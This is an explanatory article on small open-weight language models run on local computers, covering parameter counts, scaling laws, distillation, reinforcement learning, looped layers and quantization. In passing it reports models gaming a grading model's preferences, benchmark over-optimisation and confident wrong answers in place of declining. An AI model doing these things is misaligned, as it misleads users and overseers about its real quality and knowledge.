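# Small language models on your own computer: why they can handle everyday technical and business work, and what the evidence shows

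## What small local models are and what "good enough" means

A small language model is a program that reads and writes text and has few enough internal settings to run on a laptop or a single graphics card. The better-known large models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run in data centres, and people use them over the internet. Alibaba, Google, IBM, Mistral AI and other companies publish small models that anyone can download, and many users think these are good enough for most daily work. That claim is hard to judge because writers disagree on what "small" and "good enough" mean.

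### How a language model produces text

A language model repeatedly predicts what is likely to come next in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word each. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. After "Your refund will arrive within five", the token "business" might get 60%, "working" 25% and "elephants" almost 0%. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. A 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds of this. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

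The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which IBM's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* calls "numerical settings". Training starts with more or less random values and gradually adjusts them until the model's predictions come close to the tokens that actually follow in a huge collection of text. Everything the model learns, from grammar to the capital of Peru, is stored in these parameters. People measure a model's size in billions of parameters, so a 9B model has nine billion.

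A model's parameters, also called weights, are numbers that a company can store in a file. If anyone can download that file, the model is open-weight. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machine and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one kind of task. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the file. The user sends text over the internet, usually pays by the token, and depends on the provider to keep that version running.

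A local model runs on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls. An open-weight model can be run this way, but many companies also rent out access to open-weight models from their own data centres, and someone who uses Alibaba's Qwen that way is using a hosted model. Open-weight models are also not necessarily fully open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that weights without the training data and code leave later users stuck with the developer's early design decisions. That may not matter much to someone who wants to summarise contracts on an office computer. The licence matters more, and it can allow broad use. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba's newest open model can be modified and used commercially, and that it runs in common local programs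 such as Ollama and llama.cpp.

### Total size and active size

In the simplest design, called dense, the model uses every parameter to produce every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* describes one such model, Inkling, a very large open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. In nearly all of its layers, each token goes through six experts selected from 256, plus two that are always on. The model has 975 billion parameters in total, of which about 41 billion, or some 4%, are active for any one token.

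The total decides how much memory the model needs. The selector may choose different experts for the next token, so all of them have to be within quick reach. The active count mostly decides speed. To produce a token, the processor has to fetch the active parameters from memory, and when one person is using one machine the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. This gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (parameters read per token × bytes per parameter)

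Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) uses a ceiling of this kind to compare models, with a bandwidth of 614 gigabytes per second and two bytes per parameter. On those assumptions a dense 27B model has to read 54 gigabytes for each token and cannot exceed about 11 tokens per second, so the 300-word reply takes at least 35 seconds. A dense 9B model could manage 34 tokens per second. Inkling 2 Mini, a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters in total, reads 5.4 billion per token and could reach 57. It is nearly three times the size of the 9B model and still faster. But at two bytes per parameter it would fill 53 gigabytes of memory where the 9B model fills 18. (Compression shrinks both figures; Inkling 2 Mini takes about 20 gigabytes in the form its makers released.)

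Total size also affects how much factual knowledge a model has. Inkling 2 Mini sends each token through its middle layers three times, which improves its reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab found that the extra passes did not improve its factual knowledge, and that knowledge is "mostly a function of total parameter count".

Published parameter counts for the same model can also differ. Thinking Machines Lab gives Inkling 2 Mini 3.4 billion active parameters and, because of the repeated passes, 5.4 billion "weight activations" per token. In *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, calls the 5.4 billion "active" and counts 3.1 billion unique weights per text token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B indicates 35 billion parameters with 3 billion active, but Qwen's page for the model on the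 download site Hugging Face lists 57 billion. Most of the difference appears to be a lookup table of short text patterns. According to Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running the model at home, the table can stay on the computer's disk, and the software reads only the rows it needs. The model is therefore a partial exception to the rule that total size determines memory use. At eight bits per parameter, the download is 62.3 gigabytes, of which 40.5 have to be in memory.

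### Where the line falls

Here, a small model has fewer than 20 billion parameters, counting both active and inactive ones. This cutoff is a convention, but it is practical because 20 billion parameters take up about 10 gigabytes at four bits each, a common level of compression. That leaves some room on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table sorts the main current model families by this cutoff, with sizes in billions of parameters.

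| Models | Maker | Total | Active per token, where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below the line** | | | |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | Alibaba | 0.8 to 9 | |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B, 12B | Google | about 5, 8 and 12 | about 2 (E2B) and 4 (E4B) |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral AI | 3 to 14 | |
| Granite 4.2 3B | IBM | 3 | |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B, 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 3.7 and 7 | |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB | 2.6 | |
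| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | 1.7 | |
| **Above the line** | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | about 21 | about 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Google | 26 | about 4 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | 26.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27 | |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35, or 57 with its lookup table | about 3 |

The "E" in Google's model names E2B and E4B stands for "effective" because the number leaves out large embedding tables. The models therefore have more than 2 and 4 billion parameters in total, but still far fewer than 20 billion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is slightly over that limit, though counting it as small would do little harm.

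New small models come out every few weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* includes K2 Horizon, MiniCPM5, LFM3 and Granite 4.2. In its companion list, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, the 7B version of K2 Horizon ranks highest among models under 20 billion parameters. Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, is the first Qwen4 model with open weights, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), and Alibaba has said that more small and mid-size ones will follow. At the time of that release, there was no open-weight Qwen4 model under 20 billion parameters.

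The titles of those two lists show how loosely people use the word "small". Artificial Analysis calls a model "tiny" up to 4 billion parameters and "small" up to 40 billion, so at least half of the models it ranks as small would not fit comfortably on an ordinary laptop. It counts total parameters, but other writers count only active ones, which makes a much bigger difference to which models qualify. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a much-quoted study of local models, defines a small, local model as one with at most 20 billion *active* parameters. That includes gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters in total and needs some 60 gigabytes of memory even after heavy compression. The paper also defines frontier models, the most capable of their day, as those with at least 100 billion parameters, so its definitions, read literally, make gpt-oss-120b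 both a small model and a frontier model.

Counting only active parameters makes sense in a paper about electricity, because a model that computes less per token uses less power, but it is a poor guide for deciding what to install. The study's headline figure, that local models can handle 88.7% of ordinary single-turn questions, comes from a pool that includes this 120-billion-parameter model, so it is not a result for laptop-sized models alone.

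### Matching the best model and meeting the standard

People who say that small models are good enough may mean that a small model equals the best hosted model, or only that it meets the standard a particular task requires. People often treat evidence against the first claim as if it refuted the second. Enthusiasts make the reverse mistake when they say a model has caught up with the best hosted models after seeing only that it did their job.

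Suppose a shop receives 1,000 support emails a day and wants each one in the right queue: billing, delivery, returns, technical faults or everything else. In this invented example, the best hosted model files 97% of them correctly and a 4B model on the office computer files 94%, so the hosted model misfiles 30 emails a day and the small one misfiles 60. If a colleague who finds a stray email can forward it in a minute, the small model's 30 extra errors add half an hour of staff work a day. If the manager had asked for 90%, because that is about what the temps used to achieve, the small model is good enough, even though it is less accurate than the hosted one.

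Now suppose one of the queues is for reports of overheating chargers, where a lost email could lead to a house fire. The manager might want 99.9% on that queue. The same 4B model falls short of that standard, and the hosted model may well fall short too, in which case matching it isn't good enough. The standard for a task depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone is likely to catch it, so no single score can settle whether small models are good enough.

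Another problem with claims that small models match the best hosted model is that the best hosted model keeps changing. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis published *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). The two models it described had 27 and 31 billion parameters, so neither was small by the 20-billion limit. GPT-5 dated from August 2025, and by the time of the article OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, which scored well above GPT-5 and both open models. The open models matched GPT-5's overall score but trailed it badly on factual knowledge.

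Most of the research measures whether local models match frontier models, because that is easier to measure than whether an answer is good enough. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count a query as covered when a local model's answer holds up against a frontier model's. The best single local model of 2025 covered 71.3% of queries, and for 88.7% of queries, at least one model in the pool did. Neither number measures how often an answer was good enough for the person who asked. A slightly clumsier email would count as a loss even if the sender would have been happy to use it. And when the frontier model is wrong, a local model can match it by also being wrong.

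### What everyday work consists of

If the standard depends on the task, it helps to know what people use these systems for. The fullest evidence comes from a 2025 study of ChatGPT by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, which used automated methods to sort conversations by topic (1.5 million of them, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that three topics make up about 77% of use: practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice (29%), seeking information (24%, up from 14% a year earlier), and writing (24%, down from 36%). Programming accounts for 4.2% of messages, according to the commentary *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, which is much less than public discussion would suggest.

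Writing is more common in work-related messages, making up 40% of them according to eDiscovery Today's summary of the same study, *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025). In two thirds of the writing requests, users supply text and ask for changes to it.

That last figure is encouraging for small models, because someone who pastes in a draft and asks for a shorter version has already provided the facts, so the model needs little stored knowledge. When someone is seeking information, the answer has to come from the model's parameters unless it can search or consult documents, and models with fewer total parameters store less knowledge. The 77% is a share of topics, so it should not be read, as it sometimes is, as the share of work that a small model can do. "Writing" covers both a two-line apology to a customer and a grant application, and the study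 did not test any small model on either.

Usage also varies a good deal from user to user. Anthropic examined 207,049 Claude sessions to see how people use the model for research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of them, and for 48.1% in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An analyst's tasks are very different from the average ChatGPT user's, so a small model that suits one may not suit the other.

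Both studies leave out much business use. The ChatGPT study covers only consumer plans, so it excludes company accounts and software that calls a model directly, with nobody typing into a chat window. It would not count the shop's email sorter, or a program that copies totals from scanned invoices into a ledger, tags a backlog of complaints overnight or turns a manager's question into a database query. These jobs are repetitive, narrow and easy to check against past records, which makes them good candidates for a small model, but chat logs provide almost no evidence of how common they are.

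Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, which a count of chat topics would not show. But all 58 companies used a hosted model, so the interviews don't show how many of the same jobs a local 9B model would have done well enough.

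## How training gets more ability out of fewer parameters

A developer who wants a language model to make fewer errors can give it more parameters or train it on more text. Either choice takes more computing. The total for a training run is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where compute is a count of additions and multiplications. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training software performs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. On a fixed budget, a model half the size can therefore train on twice as much text.

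### Trading size for data

Until 2022 the leading labs spent most of the budget on size. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) saw only one or two tokens of text per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). DeepMind researchers then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, which they published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

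L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the training text grows. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict every next word of human writing. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

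The experiments suggested that, for a fixed amount of compute, it is best to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70B model, with the same compute as Gopher but on four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher, with four times the parameters, scored 60.0%.

The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't count the computing needed to run the model afterwards. An 8B model needs about a ninth as much computing per generated token as a 70B model, and it fits on a laptop. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers train small models far past 20 tokens per parameter for this reason. The table shows what the formula gives when an 8B model trains on 15 trillion tokens instead of the 160 billion it would get under the rule. The last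 column uses a later correction of the formula's constants.

| Model | Training tokens | Compute (10^23 operations) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 160 billion | 0.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 | 1.95 | 2.02 |
| 70B | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 8B | unlimited | unlimited | 1.86 | 1.99 |

Under the 2022 constants, the extra text gives the 8B model a predicted loss of 1.95, almost the same as the 70B model's 1.94, but its training takes about a fifth more compute than the 70B model's. At either loss, a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 14%.

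The correction comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart and refitted the formula. The new fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. The published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's other results, while the corrected ones give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that the ratio stays much the same at every budget because the exponents a and b are almost equal.

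With the corrected constants, the extra text still closes about three quarters of the gap between the two models. But the 8B model could never close all of it, because its size alone adds 0.17 to the loss. Even with unlimited text, its loss would only fall to 1.99, slightly above the 70B model's 1.97. Under the older constants, it could have reached a lower loss than the larger model.

The second decimal in either column is not very reliable, though, because the experiments stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and 15 trillion tokens is thirty times as many. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get less accurate the further they go beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it.

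Current small models exceed the rule by even more. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) describes Olmicro, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released on 30 November 2026. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters and trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, or about 1,950 per parameter. SmolLM3, a 3B model, trained on 11.2 trillion, or about 3,700 per parameter. On the institute's own set of tests, the largest Olmicro model averages 56.5 and SmolLM3 averages 56.7. SmolLM3's extra six trillion tokens seem to have improved its score very little, although the models also differ in design and training text.

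### Learning from a larger model

Ordinary training text contains only one next word at each point in a sentence. If a web page reads "Your refund will arrive within five business days", the model learns from that page that "business" followed "five". It doesn't learn that "working" would have been nearly as good, or that "elephants" would have been much worse.

Distillation supplies this missing information. A larger model, the teacher, reads the same text and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The smaller model, the student, then trains to reproduce the whole set of probabilities. A common measure of how far it falls short is

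distillation loss = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "business" 60%, "working" 25% and everything else together 15%, while the student gives them 40%, 10% and 50%. Treating "everything else" as one token, the loss is 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 2.5 + 0.15 × ln 0.3, or about 0.29. It falls to zero when the two agree. Training on the web page alone would push the student towards "business" and away from everything else, including "working". The teacher's probabilities raise both.

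Developers usually need the teacher's weights to use its full probabilities, and the process is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens. A cruder method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. This works with any teacher that produces good answers, but it gives the student only one next token at each point.

Both methods have a weakness if the student trains only on text it didn't write. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. A student that has seen only clean solutions to arithmetic problems may never have learned what to do after writing that 7 × 8 is 54. Developers therefore also let the student write an answer and have the teacher assign probabilities at every position. The teacher will give "54" a low probability, so the student gets a correction at the exact token where the answer went wrong.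 Each round takes longer because the student has to write new text first.

Before fine-tuning, Olmicro 2.7B solved 1.5% of the problems on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. After fine-tuning on a collection of written-out solutions, it solved 35%, Local Model Watch reports, close to the 38.9% solved by Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5 4B. Such collections usually come from larger models, so training on them is the cruder form of distillation. Written-out steps help most in contest mathematics, so a similar improvement in drafting customer emails would be surprising.

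Pruning shrinks a larger model by removing the parts that contribute least. To find them, the developer runs sample text through the model and estimates how much each layer, internal unit or expert matters to the output. The remaining parameters then need further training to make up for the damage. Because they already hold useful values, this can take much less training than building a new model.

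Developers often combine the two techniques. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that the makers of Inkling 2 Mini (26.4 billion parameters in total, so above the 20-billion line) cut two thirds of its experts during training. They then retrained it on one trillion tokens from a larger Inkling model. That is about 38 tokens per parameter, compared with 1,950 for Olmicro. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from pruning, because it leaves out the training that the larger models needed first.

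### Choosing and writing the training text

The loss formula counts every token equally, but a model learns more from a page of chemistry notes than from a page of cookie warnings. Developers start with a copy of much of the public web and remove duplicates, menus and spam. Many then train a small program to rate the remaining pages, for example by how closely they resemble textbooks, and keep the best or repeat them several times during training. They also have larger models write new text, such as exercises with solutions, or clearer versions of muddled web pages. Such text is called synthetic data, and it overlaps with distillation when a stronger model writes it.

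What a model stores matters more when the model is small, because it has less room for information nobody needs. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that putting the name of the source website at the start of each training document significantly increased the amount of knowledge a model could store. It also found that models learn on their own which sites are rich in facts and prioritize them.

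Bi and colleagues, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the text is of higher quality. This may partly explain why Olmicro kept up with SmolLM3 on less than half the text.

For some of the most widely used small models, outsiders cannot tell how much of the performance comes from the training data. According to *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, Alibaba has not disclosed the training data or methods for its Qwen3.5 models, the smallest of which has 0.8 billion parameters.

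### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs no example solutions. The model tries the same problem several times, and a program checks each final answer against the known one or runs the code the model wrote. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above that average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training software makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

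The institute applied this directly to the untuned Olmicro 2.7B. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems of high-school to contest level, rose from 37.4% to 77.3% after 400 training steps, according to Local Model Watch. Scores at least doubled for every size of Olmicro, down to 275 million parameters. Training took less than seven hours on a single server for the models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

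The model gained forty points in 400 steps, too few for it to have learned much new mathematics. It had probably already picked up most of the methods from its training text and became better at choosing them, carrying them through and stating a clear answer. On the harder AIME problems, its score rose less, from 1.5% to 14.5%, well below the 35% that Olmicro reached by training on written-out solutions. A model that almost never solves a problem gets few successes to learn from, so a small model may need to imitate a stronger one first.

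The method also depends on being able to check answers automatically. A program can check whether a database query returns the right rows or an invoice total matches the ledger, but it can't easily check whether a reply to an angry customer strikes the right tone. Developers can have another model grade such replies, but the student model then learns to write whatever the grading model rates highly, even if the tone is wrong.

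### Using the same layers more than once

A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each token's data normally passes through each layer once. More layers give the model more steps of computation, but they also add parameters. In a looped model, the data passes through some of the layers several times, which adds steps without adding parameters.

Inkling 2 Mini runs each token through the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times, so each token gets 48 layers' worth of computation from 24 layers' worth of parameters. Constantin reports that in the maker's own comparison, a version without loops cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computation in use to match the looped one.

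Thinking Machines Lab also built a research version that can run with different numbers of loops. The longest tasks it could handle without writing out intermediate steps would take a person 16 seconds when the model made one pass and 37 seconds when it made three. On a test of long multi-step reasoning, scores kept rising up to ten loops, twice as many as the model had trained with.

The company says loops let the model reach an answer in fewer tokens, which is true compared with the same model running fewer loops, but not compared with every competitor. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 38% more tokens than the dense Qwen3.8-27B to reach the same overall score. Inkling 2 Mini still used about 2.8 times less computing, because so few of its parameters are active for each token.

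Looping suits home computers, which tend to run out of memory before they run out of computing power. The drawback is that the processor has to read the looped parameters again on every pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) notes that several research groups have released looped models of 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, well under the 20-billion line. These groups include Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who describe their work in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*.

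### How fast ability per parameter has grown

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the most quoted estimate of the combined effect of such improvements. It defines a model's density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a model built to a fixed reference recipe would need to get the same test scores. If a 3B model performs as well as a 9B reference model, its density is 3.

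No full range of reference models existed, so the researchers estimated the scores such models would get. They first trained six very small models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula like the one above to predict loss from model size and the amount of training text. They then used larger finished models to fit a curve that predicts test scores from loss. With both fits, they could work backwards from any test score to an effective size, assuming the reference model was trained on one trillion tokens.

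The researchers measured the density of 29 open models released from February 2023 onwards, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama models had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The researchers drew a line through the highest densities at each date and found that the maximum doubled roughly every 3.3 months. They give the example of the 2.4B MiniCPM model from February 2024, which matched or beat the 7B Mistral model from September 2023.

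Much of this growth came from using more text. Xiao and colleagues credit larger and cleaner training sets, and note that the first Llama trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By a rough calculation with the corrected Chinchilla constants, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23B model trained on one trillion, which would give it a density of about 2.9 with no other improvement. Developers can't rely on adding text indefinitely, because each further increase brings a smaller gain.

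Flaws in the benchmarks also distort density. If developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, deliberately or by training on text that resembles the questions, scores rise and so does the calculated ability per parameter. If such tuning has become more common over the years, the estimated doubling time is too short. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers have over-optimised models for benchmarks. They left out models tuned to follow instructions, partly to reduce this problem, but many developers now include material like that used for instruction tuning in the main training run.

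Density also doesn't account for how much a model writes before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 9B scored 32 on the firm's general index in March 2026, about twice the score of the next best models under 10 billion parameters from other makers. It produced about 260 million tokens during the tests, compared with 98 million for Qwen3.5 27B. Some of the small model's ability per parameter therefore came from writing more per question, which means a longer wait for answers on a laptop.

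In the same study, Xiao and colleagues compared several models made by distillation or pruning with the larger models they came from. The compressed models included Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which derive from an 8B model. Only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its parent. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the developers had not trained the compressed models for long enough. Compression may still be a good choice for someone who needs a 3B model, because this comparison doesn't show whether a compressed 3B model beats one that cost as much to train from scratch.

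### What the parameters can hold

Reasoning methods take up little space compared with the number of problems they solve. A model that has learned long multiplication can multiply millions of pairs of numbers without storing the answers. But it has to store a fact such as the year a provincial museum opened, because no improvement in training will let it derive the year. If the year could be any between 1500 and 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice).

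Researchers have measured how much information a model can store per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* used invented facts, whose information content is known exactly, and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

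At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, an 8B model can hold 16 to 32 billion bits, or 2 to 4 gigabytes. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a 7B model can hold 14 billion bits, which is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

Small models remember far less than that comparison suggests. The limits apply under ideal training, where facts are repeated many times, but most facts on the web appear only a few times. Parameters also have to store grammar, reasoning methods and everything else the model can do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take a model of about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

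Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity to test whether newer models store more facts per parameter than older ones. Many are about the founding year of an institution or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. If factual recall had grown at the pace of the densing law, scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted the scores better than active size.

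Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This removed some of the cases where a smaller model knew more, so the link between size and knowledge looks more consistent than it is. The omission affects the finding about time less, because that finding compares older and newer models of similar size.

Alibaba's models show the same pattern. Qwen3 4B has a general score of 18, and its successor, Qwen3.5 4B, scores 27. Artificial Analysis reports that the share of correct answers on AA-Omniscience, a difficult test of factual recall, barely changed, from 12.7% to 12.8%. Qwen3.5 9B, with more than twice the parameters, reached 14.7%.

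The test also measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model either got wrong or declined. The rate was 80% for Qwen3.5 4B and 82% for the 9B model. Out of 100 questions, the 9B model would answer about 15 correctly, get 70 wrong and decline 15. Everyday questions are easier, so a user would see a higher proportion of correct answers, but the wrong answers would sound just as confident as the right ones.

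Training can make a small model guess less, but it can't fill the gaps in the model's knowledge. A model needs no extra facts to say that it doesn't know, and developers can reward it for saying so. The older Qwen3 4B had a hallucination rate of 84%, so Alibaba has made only a little progress. To get the facts it lacks, a small model has to search documents or the web.

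## Fitting a model into the memory of an ordinary computer

A parameter can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of information, yet developers usually publish each one as a 16-bit number. That leaves room for compression, and without it many small models would not fit on an ordinary laptop. The memory that the parameters need is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

so a 9B model takes 18 gigabytes at 16 bits, 9 at 8 bits and 4.5 at 4 bits. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory cannot load the 16-bit version. The 8-bit version takes up more than half the memory, which is tight once a browser is open, while the 4-bit version leaves over 11 gigabytes for everything else.

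### Rounding the parameters

Quantization replaces each parameter with a small whole number. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on a local computer, divides the parameters into blocks of 32, stores one scale per block, and rounds each parameter to a whole-number multiple of that scale (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). In a 4-bit format, the whole number ranges from −8 to 7. When the model runs, the program multiplies each whole number by its block's scale to recover roughly the original value.

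For example, five parameters from one block might be 0.13, −0.70, 0.33, 0.04 and −0.41. To set the scale, the program can simply divide the largest of them, ignoring signs, by the largest whole number available. At 4 bits that number is 7, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. The program then divides 0.33 by 0.10 to get 3.3, which it rounds and stores as 3 and later restores as 0.30.

| Original | Stored at 4 bits | Restored from 4 bits | Restored from 3 bits | Restored from 2 bits |
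|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.41 | −4 | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.70 |

At 4 bits, rounding changes no value by more than 0.04. At 3 bits, the largest whole number is 3, so the scale grows to 0.23, and 0.13 and 0.33 round to the same number. At 2 bits, every value becomes either 0 or −0.70.

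Small blocks limit how many parameters an unusually large value affects. If this block also contained a parameter of 7.0, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0 and four of the five numbers above would round to zero. The other blocks have their own scales, so they would be unaffected.

The scales take up space too. A 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters adds half a bit per parameter, so the simplest 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits, and a 9B model needs 5.1 gigabytes. A more popular format, Q4_K_M, keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. Kurt's Q4_K_M copy of Llama 3.1 8B came to about 4.9 bits per parameter, and at that rate a 9B model needs 5.5 gigabytes.

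### Training a model to tolerate rounding

Rounding a trained model's parameters is quick and requires no further training. The better methods, such as GPTQ, run sample text through the model to estimate which parameters affect its output most, then choose the rounded values that change the output least.

Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding instead. The training software keeps a full-precision copy of the parameters. At every step, it rounds and restores them, measures the loss with the restored values, and calculates how each parameter should change. It applies the changes to the full-precision copy, where small changes can add up until a parameter rounds to a different whole number.

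In this procedure, the software measures the error at the rounded values but corrects the unrounded ones. *QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce this mismatch. At every step, it tries several scales for each block and keeps the one that should increase the loss least.

They compared these approaches on Gemma 4 E4B, Google's model of about 8 billion parameters, using ten difficult tests of reasoning, coding and long texts. The uncompressed model averaged 38.1. In llama.cpp's simplest 4-bit format, plain rounding reduced that to 30.6. Google's quantization-aware version scored 35.6, as did the one by Counathe and colleagues. But rounding guided by sample text reached 35.2, so most of the improvement over plain rounding was available without retraining the model.

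Training helped more on LongProc, a test that requires long outputs. The uncompressed model scored 56.7, plain rounding 39.0, guided rounding 46.2 and Google's version 57.8. For long reports or programs, it is therefore worth looking for a 4-bit model that the developer trained for 4 bits.

### What each bit costs in quality

At 8 bits the losses are usually too small to notice. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.5% on Kurt's five tests at 16 bits and 69.4% at 8 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that several 8-bit methods stayed within 2.5% of full precision in most cases.

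The compression method can matter more than the number of bits. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B, a model far above the 20-billion-parameter line, answered 65.1% of questions correctly, compared with 92.1% for the 4-bit version and 95.3% for the uncompressed model.

Below 8 bits, how much performance a model loses depends on the task. Counathe and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4B model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Every row except the last shows results, in per cent, for the model rounded with GPTQ after training.

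| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (school and contest mathematics) | 98.2 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2025 (harder contest mathematics) | 77.9 | 74.8 | 49.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.6 | 70.6 | 49.4 | 0.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 72.7 | 71.4 | 63.7 | 3.2 |
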